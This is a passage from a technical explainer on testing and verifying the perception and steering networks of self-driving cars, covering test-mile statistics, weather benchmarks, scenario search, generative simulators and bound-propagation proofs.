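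Published estimates of the test miles needed differ mainly because they are based on different questions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that it takes 30 million miles to show that a car is as safe as human drivers and 30 billion to show that it is 1,000 times safer. It assumes a human death rate about three times higher than Kalra and Paddock's, and it requires a distance of 1/p, while the 3/n rule requires 3/p. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the well-known estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and it hardly matters for the 11 billion, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance.

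Perception errors can account for only part of the permitted risk, because cars also crash for other reasons. Partly for this reason, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) suggests that the tolerable rate of fatal accidents is between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human rate. The paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per 250 million km, so showing that a car meets even the least strict of these targets would take 15 billion km without a fatal accident.

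The human benchmark also changes over time. American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car only as safe as the human drivers of 1994 would have been much less safe than those of 2013.

### What large fleets and software updates change

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In 2026 Waymo reported more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving. That is still too few to show a death rate below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, because even 200 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.5. But it is more than the 161 million miles needed to show a 20% reduction in injuries, which makes comparisons with human drivers, such as Waymo's own, statistically possible.

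In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why a test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 8.8 billion in 14 years instead of 400. The contributor pointed to Tesla, which sells over a million cars a year. However, miles driven under a driver's supervision reflect the performance of the driver and the software together, not of the software alone. Driverless miles on this scale come only after release, when the public already shares the road with the cars.

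Another problem with long tests is that the software changes while they run. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires test miles from the same version, and considers it probably infeasible to carry evidence from one version of a machine-learning component to another, because nobody can explain exactly what has changed. If the fleet of 100,000 cars received an update every month, each version would drive about 52 million miles. If a version caused no deaths, the bound on its death rate would be 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

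The strict view discards too much evidence when an update changes only, say, the passenger display. Ullrich and colleagues explain that engineers can replace one module without rechecking the whole system if the interfaces between modules are fixed and the new module meets its specification. They add that this approach reaches its limits as perception, prediction and planning increasingly depend on one another. A retrained detector is hard to check this way even if its interface is fixed, because its specification can't list every pedestrian it must find.

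Bayesian methods combine test miles with the confidence that engineers already had in the system, for instance from earlier versions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends such a method to new software versions and new environments, using what engineers know about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can reduce the test miles needed. Suppose the car is either 100 times safer than human drivers or just as dangerous as they are, and engineers start out 90% sure that it is safer. They would then need only about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure. If they started at 50%, they would need about 273 million miles, almost exactly the figure from the 3/n rule. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the engineers' initial confidence, which they have to justify with other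 evidence.

A car 100 times safer than human drivers would rarely kill anyone in so short a distance, so one death counts strongly against the car being that safe. The engineers who started at 90% would then need almost 500 million miles in total. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the general formula, which uses the least favourable prior that fits what the engineers know.

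Doubts about independence weaken such claims further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if assessors are unsure whether successive miles are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce their confidence in the car, because they would also see such a run if successive miles were nearly copies of each other.

### Less severe events, extreme values and accelerated tests

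Deaths are too rare to be a practical measure, so many developers count more frequent events. In Kalra and Paddock's table, measuring injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles that measuring deaths does. Developers can also count disengagements, when the human test driver takes over or the system hands back control. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a disengagement as a stand-in for "almost an accident".

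Using such a proxy assumes that its ratio to deaths is fixed. Decades of records give this ratio for human drivers, but software can fail in a different pattern. A car that brakes at every shadow may have many minor rear-end collisions and few serious ones, while a car that drives smoothly but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed may have few minor collisions and many serious ones. Disengagements also depend on the test driver, because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car.

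Extreme value methods estimate crash rates from near misses instead of crashes. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the smallest time margin, then fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a margin of zero, which is a crash. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 encounters had a margin under 1 second and 2 had a margin under half a second. If the number falls tenfold again between half a second and zero, the estimate is one crash in 100,000 encounters.

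This assumes that crashes have the same causes as near misses and differ only in how close the car gets. That is plausible for a car that detects every pedestrian and sometimes brakes a little late. It is much less plausible for perception failures, because a car that never detects a pedestrian does not brake at all, and so may go from comfortable margins to a collision with no close calls in between. If such a collision happened once in 50,000 encounters, the real crash rate would be three times the predicted one, and the 20,000 recorded encounters would probably include none.

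Accelerated testing concentrates on dangerous situations. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes a procedure that draws on more than 200,000 miles of recorded driving. Engineers keep only the events in which another driver could endanger the automated car, such as cutting in front of it, and model the other drivers' behaviour with probability distributions. They then test the car, often in simulation, on a larger share of risky behaviour than it would meet in traffic, and convert the results to estimate how it would perform in everyday driving.

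The conversion gives each crash in the test a weight. If close cut-ins make up one in 1,000 real lane changes but half of those in the test, a crash in such a cut-in counts as 1/500 of a crash. This is valid only if the engineers know how often dangerous behaviour occurs on real roads. If close cut-ins actually make up one in 200 real lane changes, the test will underestimate their contribution to the crash rate by a factor of five.

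The method also assumes that the discarded driving was harmless. Events that look dangerous because of what other drivers do are a poor sample for testing a detector, which may fail on an empty road at sunset when one person steps off the kerb. If engineers select events using the detector's own output, the test will omit any pedestrians the detector never reported.

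## Searching for conditions in which perception fails

Most recorded driving repeats conditions that a detector already handles well, so engineers have to search deliberately for conditions in which it fails. They usually start with the easiest method, running the detector on images of bad conditions.

### Corrupted images and real bad weather

A corruption benchmark adds simulated fog, snow, blur or noise to ordinary recordings at several levels of severity. The scene does not change, so the original labels still apply. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, which applies 27 corruptions to camera and lidar data at five severities, giving 135 test conditions from one labelled dataset.

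Developers can train a model on the corruptions they expect in the test, and a good score is then little evidence of how it handles others. *RESBev* (2026) trains its models on five disturbances and tests them on five more, including snow, darkness and a failed camera.

The severity levels are less exact than they look. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 corruptions at five levels, but its baseline model, which scores how degraded an image is, ranked the levels consistently for only six of the corruptions. Its scores for snow hardly changed between the mildest level and the worst. Errors in the model may partly explain this, but a claim such as "robust up to level 3" still means little without seeing the images.

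Engineers also need to know how corrupted images affect driving. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), synthetic snow harmed end-to-end models more than fog or changes in brightness did. The paper's method adjusts the model while it drives. In severe fog, it recovered 58% of the lost accuracy in the planned path but reversed only 23% of the rise in collisions, so measuring path accuracy alone would overstate the method's benefit.

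Images of real bad weather are harder to collect. Foggy Driving, a dataset of real images in fog, has only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, described in *ACDC* (2021), has 4,006 street images, split equally between fog, night, rain and snow, with a class label for every pixel. Each is paired with an image of the same scene in normal conditions, which helped annotators label areas obscured by darkness or fog.

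Most ACDC results use mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, such as "person", intersection over union is the number of pixels that the network correctly gives that class, divided by the number that have that class in the network's output, the labels or both. The mIoU averages this over 19 classes, and 100 is a perfect score. The table compares two networks whose training images of driving all came from Cityscapes, which has only normal conditions. RefineNet did best overall among the five such networks in the original ACDC comparison, and SIFR comes from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026).

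| Network | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet (2021 results) | 46.4 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| SIFR (2026) | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

SIFR builds on two large vision networks that other teams trained on huge collections of general photographs. Those collections almost certainly include scenes in fog and darkness, so the conditions were not entirely new to SIFR.

Night is still the hardest condition on average across classes, but not necessarily for recognizing people. The ACDC paper also reports results for separate networks trained on each condition. The night network had the lowest mIoU, 59.2 against 68.7 for the fog network. For the class "person", however, the night network scored 67.4 and the fog network only 53.5, probably because distant people cover few pixels and fog reduces their contrast. The night network scored 58.5 in fog, while the fog network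 scored 40.7 at night, a difference that can help a team decide which data to collect first.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American dataset, and tested them on ACDC without further training. Their main score, mAP50 (mean average precision under the usual 50% overlap rule), fell by 50% to 63% at night. The miss rates given below for people are derived from the recall they report.

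| Condition | People in test | mAP50, YOLO11m | People missed, YOLO11m | People missed, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (BDD100K) | 4,242 | 68.2 | 44.8% | 40.8% |
| Fog | 238 | 68.8 | 54.6% | 47.1% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 51.7 | 57.9% | 51.8% |
| Snow | 778 | 51.6 | 52.7% | 44.3% |
| Night | 829 | 31.7 | 63.8% | 61.0% |

In fog, YOLO11m's mAP50 rose slightly although the detector missed many more people. The score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, and the detector did better on buses, of which the fog images contain only 23. At night, the overall score overstated the loss for people and cars, falling by 54% compared with 35% for people and 22% for cars. Buses and trucks account for most of the fall, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

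The comparison also mixes the effect of weather with the effects of location and camera, because the clear images come from a different dataset. Testing on ACDC's own normal-condition images, 1,503 of which have labels, would separate them.

Weather labels can also hide the cause of a failure. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded in varied weather, by how much the camera could see. The view was completely clear in 21 sequences, partly blocked in 28 and completely blocked in 9. If a score for "heavy snow" mixes partly and completely blocked views, an engineer cannot tell from it what the detector can cope with.

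In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors, trained in clear weather, on winter recordings from Michigan and sorted the frames by the number of laser points that came from falling snow. The detectors found cars more accurately as the snow got heavier. Removing the snow points raised the scores but did not change the trend. Accuracy depended most on how many laser points each car returned and how far away it was, and cars in the snowier frames returned more points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and reflects the laser more evenly. A fair test of the effect of falling snow would compare cars at the same distance with the same number of points.

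### Metamorphic tests

Weather benchmarks need labels, which are expensive. A metamorphic test doesn't need them because it compares two of the detector's outputs. Engineers change an image in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then check whether the detector's output changes accordingly.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in an image 1,280 pixels wide, in a box that runs from 900 to 940 pixels from the left edge. If the engineers mirror the image, the box should run from 1,280 − 940 = 340 to 1,280 − 900 = 380, at the same height. Three outcomes illustrate the test:

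- The detector reports a box from 346 to 386. The two boxes share 34 pixels of a combined width of 46, an overlap of 74%, so the detector passes under the usual 50% rule.
- It reports a box from 360 to 400. The overlap is 20 out of 60, or 33%, so it fails.
- It reports nothing, and fails.

A failure in a metamorphic test shows that the detector was wrong on at least one of the two images, but not on which one. If the detector had drawn a box around a shadow in the original image, losing that box in the altered image is an improvement. A detector that misses a pedestrian in both images passes the test, so the failure rate is not the detector's miss rate.

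The expected relation also has to be true. Mirroring a street image puts traffic on the wrong side and reverses lettering, so it is a fair test of detecting pedestrians but not of reading road signs. Darkening an image is a fair test only while a person could still find the pedestrian in it.

When the output is a number, engineers have to decide how much change to allow. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. Added rain or blur should hardly affect the angle, but the prediction always moves a little. The test allowed the squared change to reach λ times the network's average squared error on the unchanged images. A small λ flags many harmless changes, and a large one lets real errors through.

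Metamorphic tests also work on whole scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues, for example, added a distant, irrelevant car to a scenario and checked whether the scenario stayed in the same group.

### How an optimiser picks the next scenario

Single images cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time, so engineers also search in simulation. They describe a scenario by a few settings, such as the height of the sun, the brightness of the pedestrian's coat and the moment the pedestrian steps out. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and running them all at 20 seconds each would take 23 days of simulated driving. An optimiser tries to find the failures in far fewer runs by using the results so far to choose the next combination.

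The search needs a quantity to minimise. The distance at which the detector first reports a pedestrian is more informative about perception than the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Under the assumptions of Feifel and colleagues, a car at 30 km/h must detect a pedestrian from at least 22 metres away.

Suppose the first three runs vary only the sun's height. The detector first detects the pedestrian at 60 metres with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, at 52 metres with it at 25 degrees, and at 31 metres with it at 5 degrees. Bayesian optimisation, a common method, fits a statistical model to these results and predicts the distance for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It might predict 43 metres, give or take 5, for 15 degrees and 27 metres, give or take 4, for 2 degrees. A typical rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction and picks the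 setting with the lowest result. That gives 33 metres for 15 degrees and 19 for 2 degrees, so the next run puts the sun at 2 degrees. The optimiser adds the new result to the model and repeats the process, with all the settings varying together.

If the detector never reports the pedestrian, the distance is zero no matter how close it came to doing so. Engineers can then use the highest confidence score the pedestrian received, which distinguishes a narrow failure, such as 0.28 against a threshold of 0.3, from a score of 0.02.

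Genetic algorithms run a batch of random scenarios, keep those that came closest to failure, and combine and slightly alter them to make the next batch. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues added a decision tree to find the regions of the settings with many failures, and concentrated the search there. On a system from the car industry, this found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the genetic search alone. The tree also defines each dangerous region by its settings, which gives engineers a candidate triggering condition.

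An unconstrained optimiser will often return hundreds of versions of one failure, which engineers then have to group. It will also exploit any unrealistic setting the search allows, such as bright sunshine on a dark road. Engineers therefore have to limit the search to combinations that can occur within the ODD, and inspect the failures before accepting them as real.

### Generated worlds

Until recently, engineers chose between simulators that artists built by hand and simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D. Reconstructions look realistic near the recording car's path but deteriorate as the simulated car moves away from it. A generative simulator instead produces new video with a neural network trained on large amounts of driving data. NVIDIA gives the example of a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car drove straight.

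NVIDIA trained its own video generator on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a run begins with one real or edited image, a text prompt that sets the weather and time of day, and a map on which boxes mark the road users. The driving model chooses a path, a separate program moves the car and the other road users, and the generator produces the next stretch of video. The driving model then responds to the video, so the test is closed-loop.

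The generator is useful for searches because engineers can change the prompt from noon to night while keeping the rest of the scene nearly the same. They can also insert an animal or an oversized object that the fleet has never recorded. The map gives the position of every road user, so it can also supply labels. These labels are wrong whenever the generator draws a pedestrian in the wrong place or not at all, and the test then counts the detector as missing a person who is not there.

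With one camera, the generator produces 68 frames a second on a single GPU, about twice real time. At that speed, generating video for 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds would take roughly 24 hours. With four cameras, it needs 16 GPUs to run in real time and generates video in blocks of about half a second. In the published set-up, the car and other road users cannot change their paths during a block, so a car at 50 km/h can travel 7 metres before it reacts to something new. The simulator causes this delay, so an engineer who ignored it would find late braking that a real car might not show.

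### How far simulated results carry over to the road

The most direct way to check simulated results is to repeat the scenarios with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such tests on a track, using a car that ran Apollo, Baidu's open driving software. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. Both figures are rough because the number of track runs was small, but they suggest that a simulated failure should be treated as a lead to investigate. Scenarios that are safe in simulation but unsafe on the track are more worrying, because testers have little reason to repeat a scenario that the car passed in simulation.

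NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with its reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec, rather than with real driving. It ran four driving models through the same 501 scenes in both, and the models ranked in the same order for total incidents. NVIDIA takes this as evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world, since NuRec closely matches the recording near the original path.

The two simulators' agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the four models differed only in having four, two or one cameras, so most engineers would have guessed their order in advance. The simulators could also agree on the ranking without producing the same failures in the same scenes, which a search depends on. The comparison counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, but the generator is most useful farther away.

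Image quality also declines during a run. NVIDIA measures it with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when the two are more alike. In a 20-second run, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. If a detector misses a pedestrian in second 18, engineers should first rule out an error in the generated video, for instance by starting a new run shortly before the miss.

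NVIDIA also ran an existing detector on the generated video to score how well it found vehicles. It scored 0.400 with the standard version of the generator and 0.376 with a faster one. These scores compare the two versions of the generator, and a developer would also want the same detector's score on matching real video.

Simulated snow and fog also differ from the real thing in their effects on perception. Yang and Bos point out that simulations of lidar in snow usually model only the flakes in the air, and so predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases. In their real recordings, snow on the cars may have outweighed that effect. In the ACDC comparison, a network trained on Cityscapes images with computer-generated fog scored 45.6 on real fog, no better than RefineNet trained on the clear originals, which scored 46.4. A network also trained on real fog scored 51.2. Synthetic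 fog may still uncover a weakness, but a detector that copes with it will not necessarily cope with real fog.

### Objects designed to fool a detector

Researchers have also made physical objects, such as altered road signs, that cause a detector to miss something or report something that is not there. Carmakers have to consider these objects because someone may use one deliberately, and because they expose weaknesses that ordinary stickers, adverts and worn signs might also trigger.

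Laboratory results exaggerate the danger to production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic papers had suggested.

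They attribute much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the detector nearly all the time. If an altered sign goes undetected in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the car still has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of detecting it at least once in 12 frames. But memory makes fake signs more dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a fake that fools the detector in only 10% of frames has a 72% chance of entering the car's memory over 12 frames.

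Updating a camera system can also make it harder to fool. McAfee (2020), in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that an altered speed-limit sign misled the camera system in older Tesla cars, while a newer version of that camera resisted it in limited tests. Combining sensors is a less certain defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that defeated camera and lidar at once in open-source driving software, mostly in simulation. A second sensor makes an attack harder, but developers cannot assume that the two will fail independently when an object is designed to fool both.

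### Neuron coverage as a stopping rule

A search can go on indefinitely, so engineers need a way to decide when to stop. For ordinary software they often use code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected error.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. It is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If 850 of 1,000 units exceed it, coverage is 85%, and testers would look for inputs that activate the other 150. The measure was attractive because it needs no labels and gives a single number that never falls as tests are added.

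The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A programmer writes a line of code to do a particular job, but a network spreads the job of recognising a pedestrian over many units, each of which also helps with other jobs. Activating every unit once therefore leaves most combinations of units untested. Coverage also depends on the threshold above which a unit counts as activated, and a low threshold gives high coverage after a few images.

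In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong link, among natural images, between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it revealed. They argue that earlier successes came from the methods used to generate the test inputs, which were already designed to find errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests to raise coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a bias towards certain answers. A team that stopped testing at 95% neuron coverage would have no good reason to think it had found most of the failures.

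### Judging whether a search was thorough

Engineers can check the search method by running it on a detector with a known weakness, for example a copy trained without any images of people carrying umbrellas, to see whether it finds the problem. They can also compare it with a random search that uses the same number of runs, because an optimiser that finds no more failures than a random search is not helping.

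Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose the first finds 30 kinds, the second finds 24, and 18 kinds appear in both. The second search found 18 of the first search's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all kinds, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. Together the searches found 36, so about four are still missing. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every kind of failure is equally easy to find. If both used a simulator that cannot render reflections on a wet road, neither could find failures caused by those reflections, and the estimate would not count them.

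When a search finds no failures in n scenarios, the 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only if engineers drew the scenarios at random, and only to that simulator and that mix of scenarios. It does not apply if an optimiser chose the scenarios, because each choice depended on earlier results and the mix does not match real traffic.

An optimiser is better than random choice at finding failures that develop gradually, such as a detection distance that shortens as the sun sinks. When a failure is isolated, such as when a particular poster behind a pedestrian makes the detector miss them, nearby tests give the optimiser no sign of it. If such a failure affects one scenario in 10,000, 3,000 random runs have only about a 26% chance of including it, and an optimiser may do no better. To rule out failures between the tested points, engineers need a proof that covers the whole range of conditions.

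## Proving limits on what a network can output

A proof has to cover a whole set of inputs at once, such as every strength of fog between none and thick, whereas a test runs the network on one input at a time. The usual method is bound propagation, which carries a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that the output cannot cross. Programs that do this, called verifiers, need the trained weights, so an outside assessor can run one only if the developer shares the network.

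### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x).

Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call that last step a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and a network for images contains thousands of them. Here the true range is easy to find. Up to x = 0.5, the first unit gives zero, so y = 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Beyond that, the two units add up to x, so y rises back to 1. The output always lies between 0.5 and 1.

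Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, handles each unit separately. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the first unit lies between 0 and 1. The second unit also lies between 0 and 1, though its negative weight makes it largest when x is smallest. Adding the two gives limits of 0 and 2 for y. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general rule for a layer, in which the upper limit uses the top of the input range for positive weights and the bottom for negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse.

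The limits are correct but too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so y can never be 2. The excess width grows with every layer, and on deep networks the limits are often too wide to be useful.

Cutting the input range into pieces recovers much of the loss. For x between 0.5 and 0.75, the first unit lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0.25 and 0.5, so y lies between 0.25 and 1. The limits for the whole range are the lowest and highest found on any piece:

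| Pieces | Limits on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.44 to 1.06 |
| True range | 0.5 to 1 |

Suppose safety requires y to stay below 1.2. It does, and sixteen pieces are enough to prove it, but four are not. If y had to stay below 0.9, no number of pieces would be enough, because y reaches 1. The limits are never narrower than the true range, so a successful proof is reliable. If an attempt fails, the network may be unsafe, or the limits may be too loose.

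If a network has one input, dividing its range into sixteen pieces means doing sixteen calculations. A colour image of 84 × 28 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and halving the range of each would mean doing 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ calculations. Dividing the input therefore works only when a few numbers describe the whole set of inputs.

### Straight lines and separate cases

CROWN, a widely used method, carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes it as passing two linear functions back from the output to the input, which bound the network's output from above and below. Each ReLU therefore needs an upper and a lower straight line. If its input z is between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 never falls below the ReLU, and the line αz never rises above it for any slope α between 0 and 1.

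In the small network, z = 2x − 1, so the upper line for the first unit is x. The second unit's input is never negative, so the unit equals 1 − x exactly. The upper limit on y is therefore x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, found without cutting the range. The lower limit depends on the slope α. With α = 0 or α = 1 it is 0, but with α = 0.5 the x cancels again and the limit is 0.5, the true minimum. The basic version of CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule, while its refinement α-CROWN searches for the best ones. In a larger network, even the best slopes give limits somewhat looser than the true ones.

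Verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) avoid that slack by treating every ReLU as two cases. They search for an input that breaks the requirement, and if they can show that none exists, the requirement holds. To check that y stays below 1.2:

- If both units are positive, y = x, and breaking the limit would take an x above 1.2.
- If only the second is positive, y = 1 − x, and x would have to be below −0.2.
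- If the second is zero, x must be 1, and then y = 1.

None of these breaks the limit for x between 0 and 1, so the requirement is proved. But every further ReLU can double the number of cases, and with 5,152 ReLUs that number can have more than 1,500 digits. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) improve Marabou, a verifier of this kind. They note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as networks grow.

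Most leading verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound, described in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The verifier first calculates straight-line limits. If these limits are enough to prove the requirement, it stops. Otherwise it picks one ReLU, splits the problem into a case where that unit's input is negative and a case where it is not, and calculates new limits for each. In the small network, a single split of the first unit gives the exact range. Ren and colleagues cut the average time by 17% to 30% by trying several splits at once. This saving is useful but small compared with the growth in the number of cases, which can double with each unit.

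### Steering in fog that nobody drove through

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to driving. They trained four small end-to-end networks to steer from camera images and tested them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two networks drove a highway loop and two drove an arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions, and the other had also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

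Verifiers need small networks, which are hard to train well. The team therefore trained a larger "teacher" network to imitate a conventional steering program, then trained the small networks to imitate the teacher. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The networks for the arterial road had to be larger, with 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs, the latter close to the teacher's 107,000.

The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so the car's centre could stray 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, before any part of the car left the lane. To turn this into a limit on steering, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a turning car. A constant steering error e, in radians, moves the car sideways by

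v²T²e / (2L),

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles. At 20 mph, with T at 1.85 seconds and L at 3.005 metres, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The team set T from the highway drives, by finding how much steering error it took for laps to leave the lane, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

They then needed a set of images that a verifier could handle. At each position along the route they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog, and blended the two pixel by pixel:

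image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear).

A single number s sets the strength of the fog, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for full fog, so splitting its range takes little compute. The team split it into 16 sub-intervals, calculated bounds for each with CROWN, and kept the worst. Four sub-intervals had been too few, because the bound in one case was 1.07 times the steering limit. α-CROWN took far longer and gave almost no improvement on so narrow a set.

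The calculation shows how far the fog can move the steering angle from the one the same network outputs for the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues averaged this deviation along the route and counted a condition as proved if the average could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even if the fog strength differed at each position. They used 133 positions on the arterial road. Testing every combination of ten fog strengths at those positions would take 10¹³³ tests, while the proof took a few minutes on one GPU.

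The table compares the results with simulated three-lap drives at full strength. It leaves out clear conditions, in which every network kept its lane and the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training | Condition | Furthest from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 1.32 ft | Proved |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not proved |
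| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft | Proved |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft | Proved |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft | Proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 1.95 ft | Not proved |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 1.00 ft | Not proved |
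| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 2.19 ft | Proved |

The verifier's results matched the drives in all six highway cases. This was partly to be expected, because the team had set T from highway drives, although the verdicts stayed the same when T varied by a factor of 1.7. The arterial road is the fairer test, and there the results matched in four of six cases. No network left its lane in a condition for which the verifier had proved it safe, but there were only five such cases. A proof is also a poor guide to the safety margin. The arterial network used up the whole 2.19 feet in low sun, where the verifier had proved it safe, but less than half of it at night, where the verifier had not.

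### The cases where proofs and drives disagree

The mixed-training network on the arterial road passed every lap in fog and at night, but the verifier could not prove that it would stay within the steering limit in either condition. Ghalan and colleagues searched for a single strength of fog or darkness that would break the limit if it applied to the whole road, and found none. When they let the strength vary from one position to the next, they found patterns that pushed the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are real outputs of the network, so a more precise verifier could not have proved it either.

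Whether this matters depends on how likely such a pattern is. Real fog is patchy, but it would need exactly the wrong strength at almost every position to keep pushing the car the same way. Engineers could consider only fog that changes gradually along the road, but the verifier would then have to analyse neighbouring positions together.

The opposite problem arose with the clear-only network on the same road. At full strength its average deviation was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a calculation at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions. The deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

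The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but those laps ran at full strength (s = 1), where the calculated deviation was acceptable, so the broken limit at s = 0.41 cannot explain the lane departures.

Averaging may be part of the explanation. The positions were about 14 metres apart, so an error of five times the limit at ten consecutive positions would last for about 140 metres of road. That would raise the average over 133 positions by only 0.38 of the limit, but by the team's formula it would take the car out of its lane in less than a second. Once a car starts to drift, its view of the road also comes from positions that the proof does not cover. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so nobody knows whether it would fail there too.

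Fog on the arterial road was difficult for other networks as well. The team trained 16 more in mixed conditions and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the road, whose tightest bends have about half the radius of those on the highway. A proof for one ODD therefore gives little reason to expect a proof for another.

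### How the blends differ from real fog

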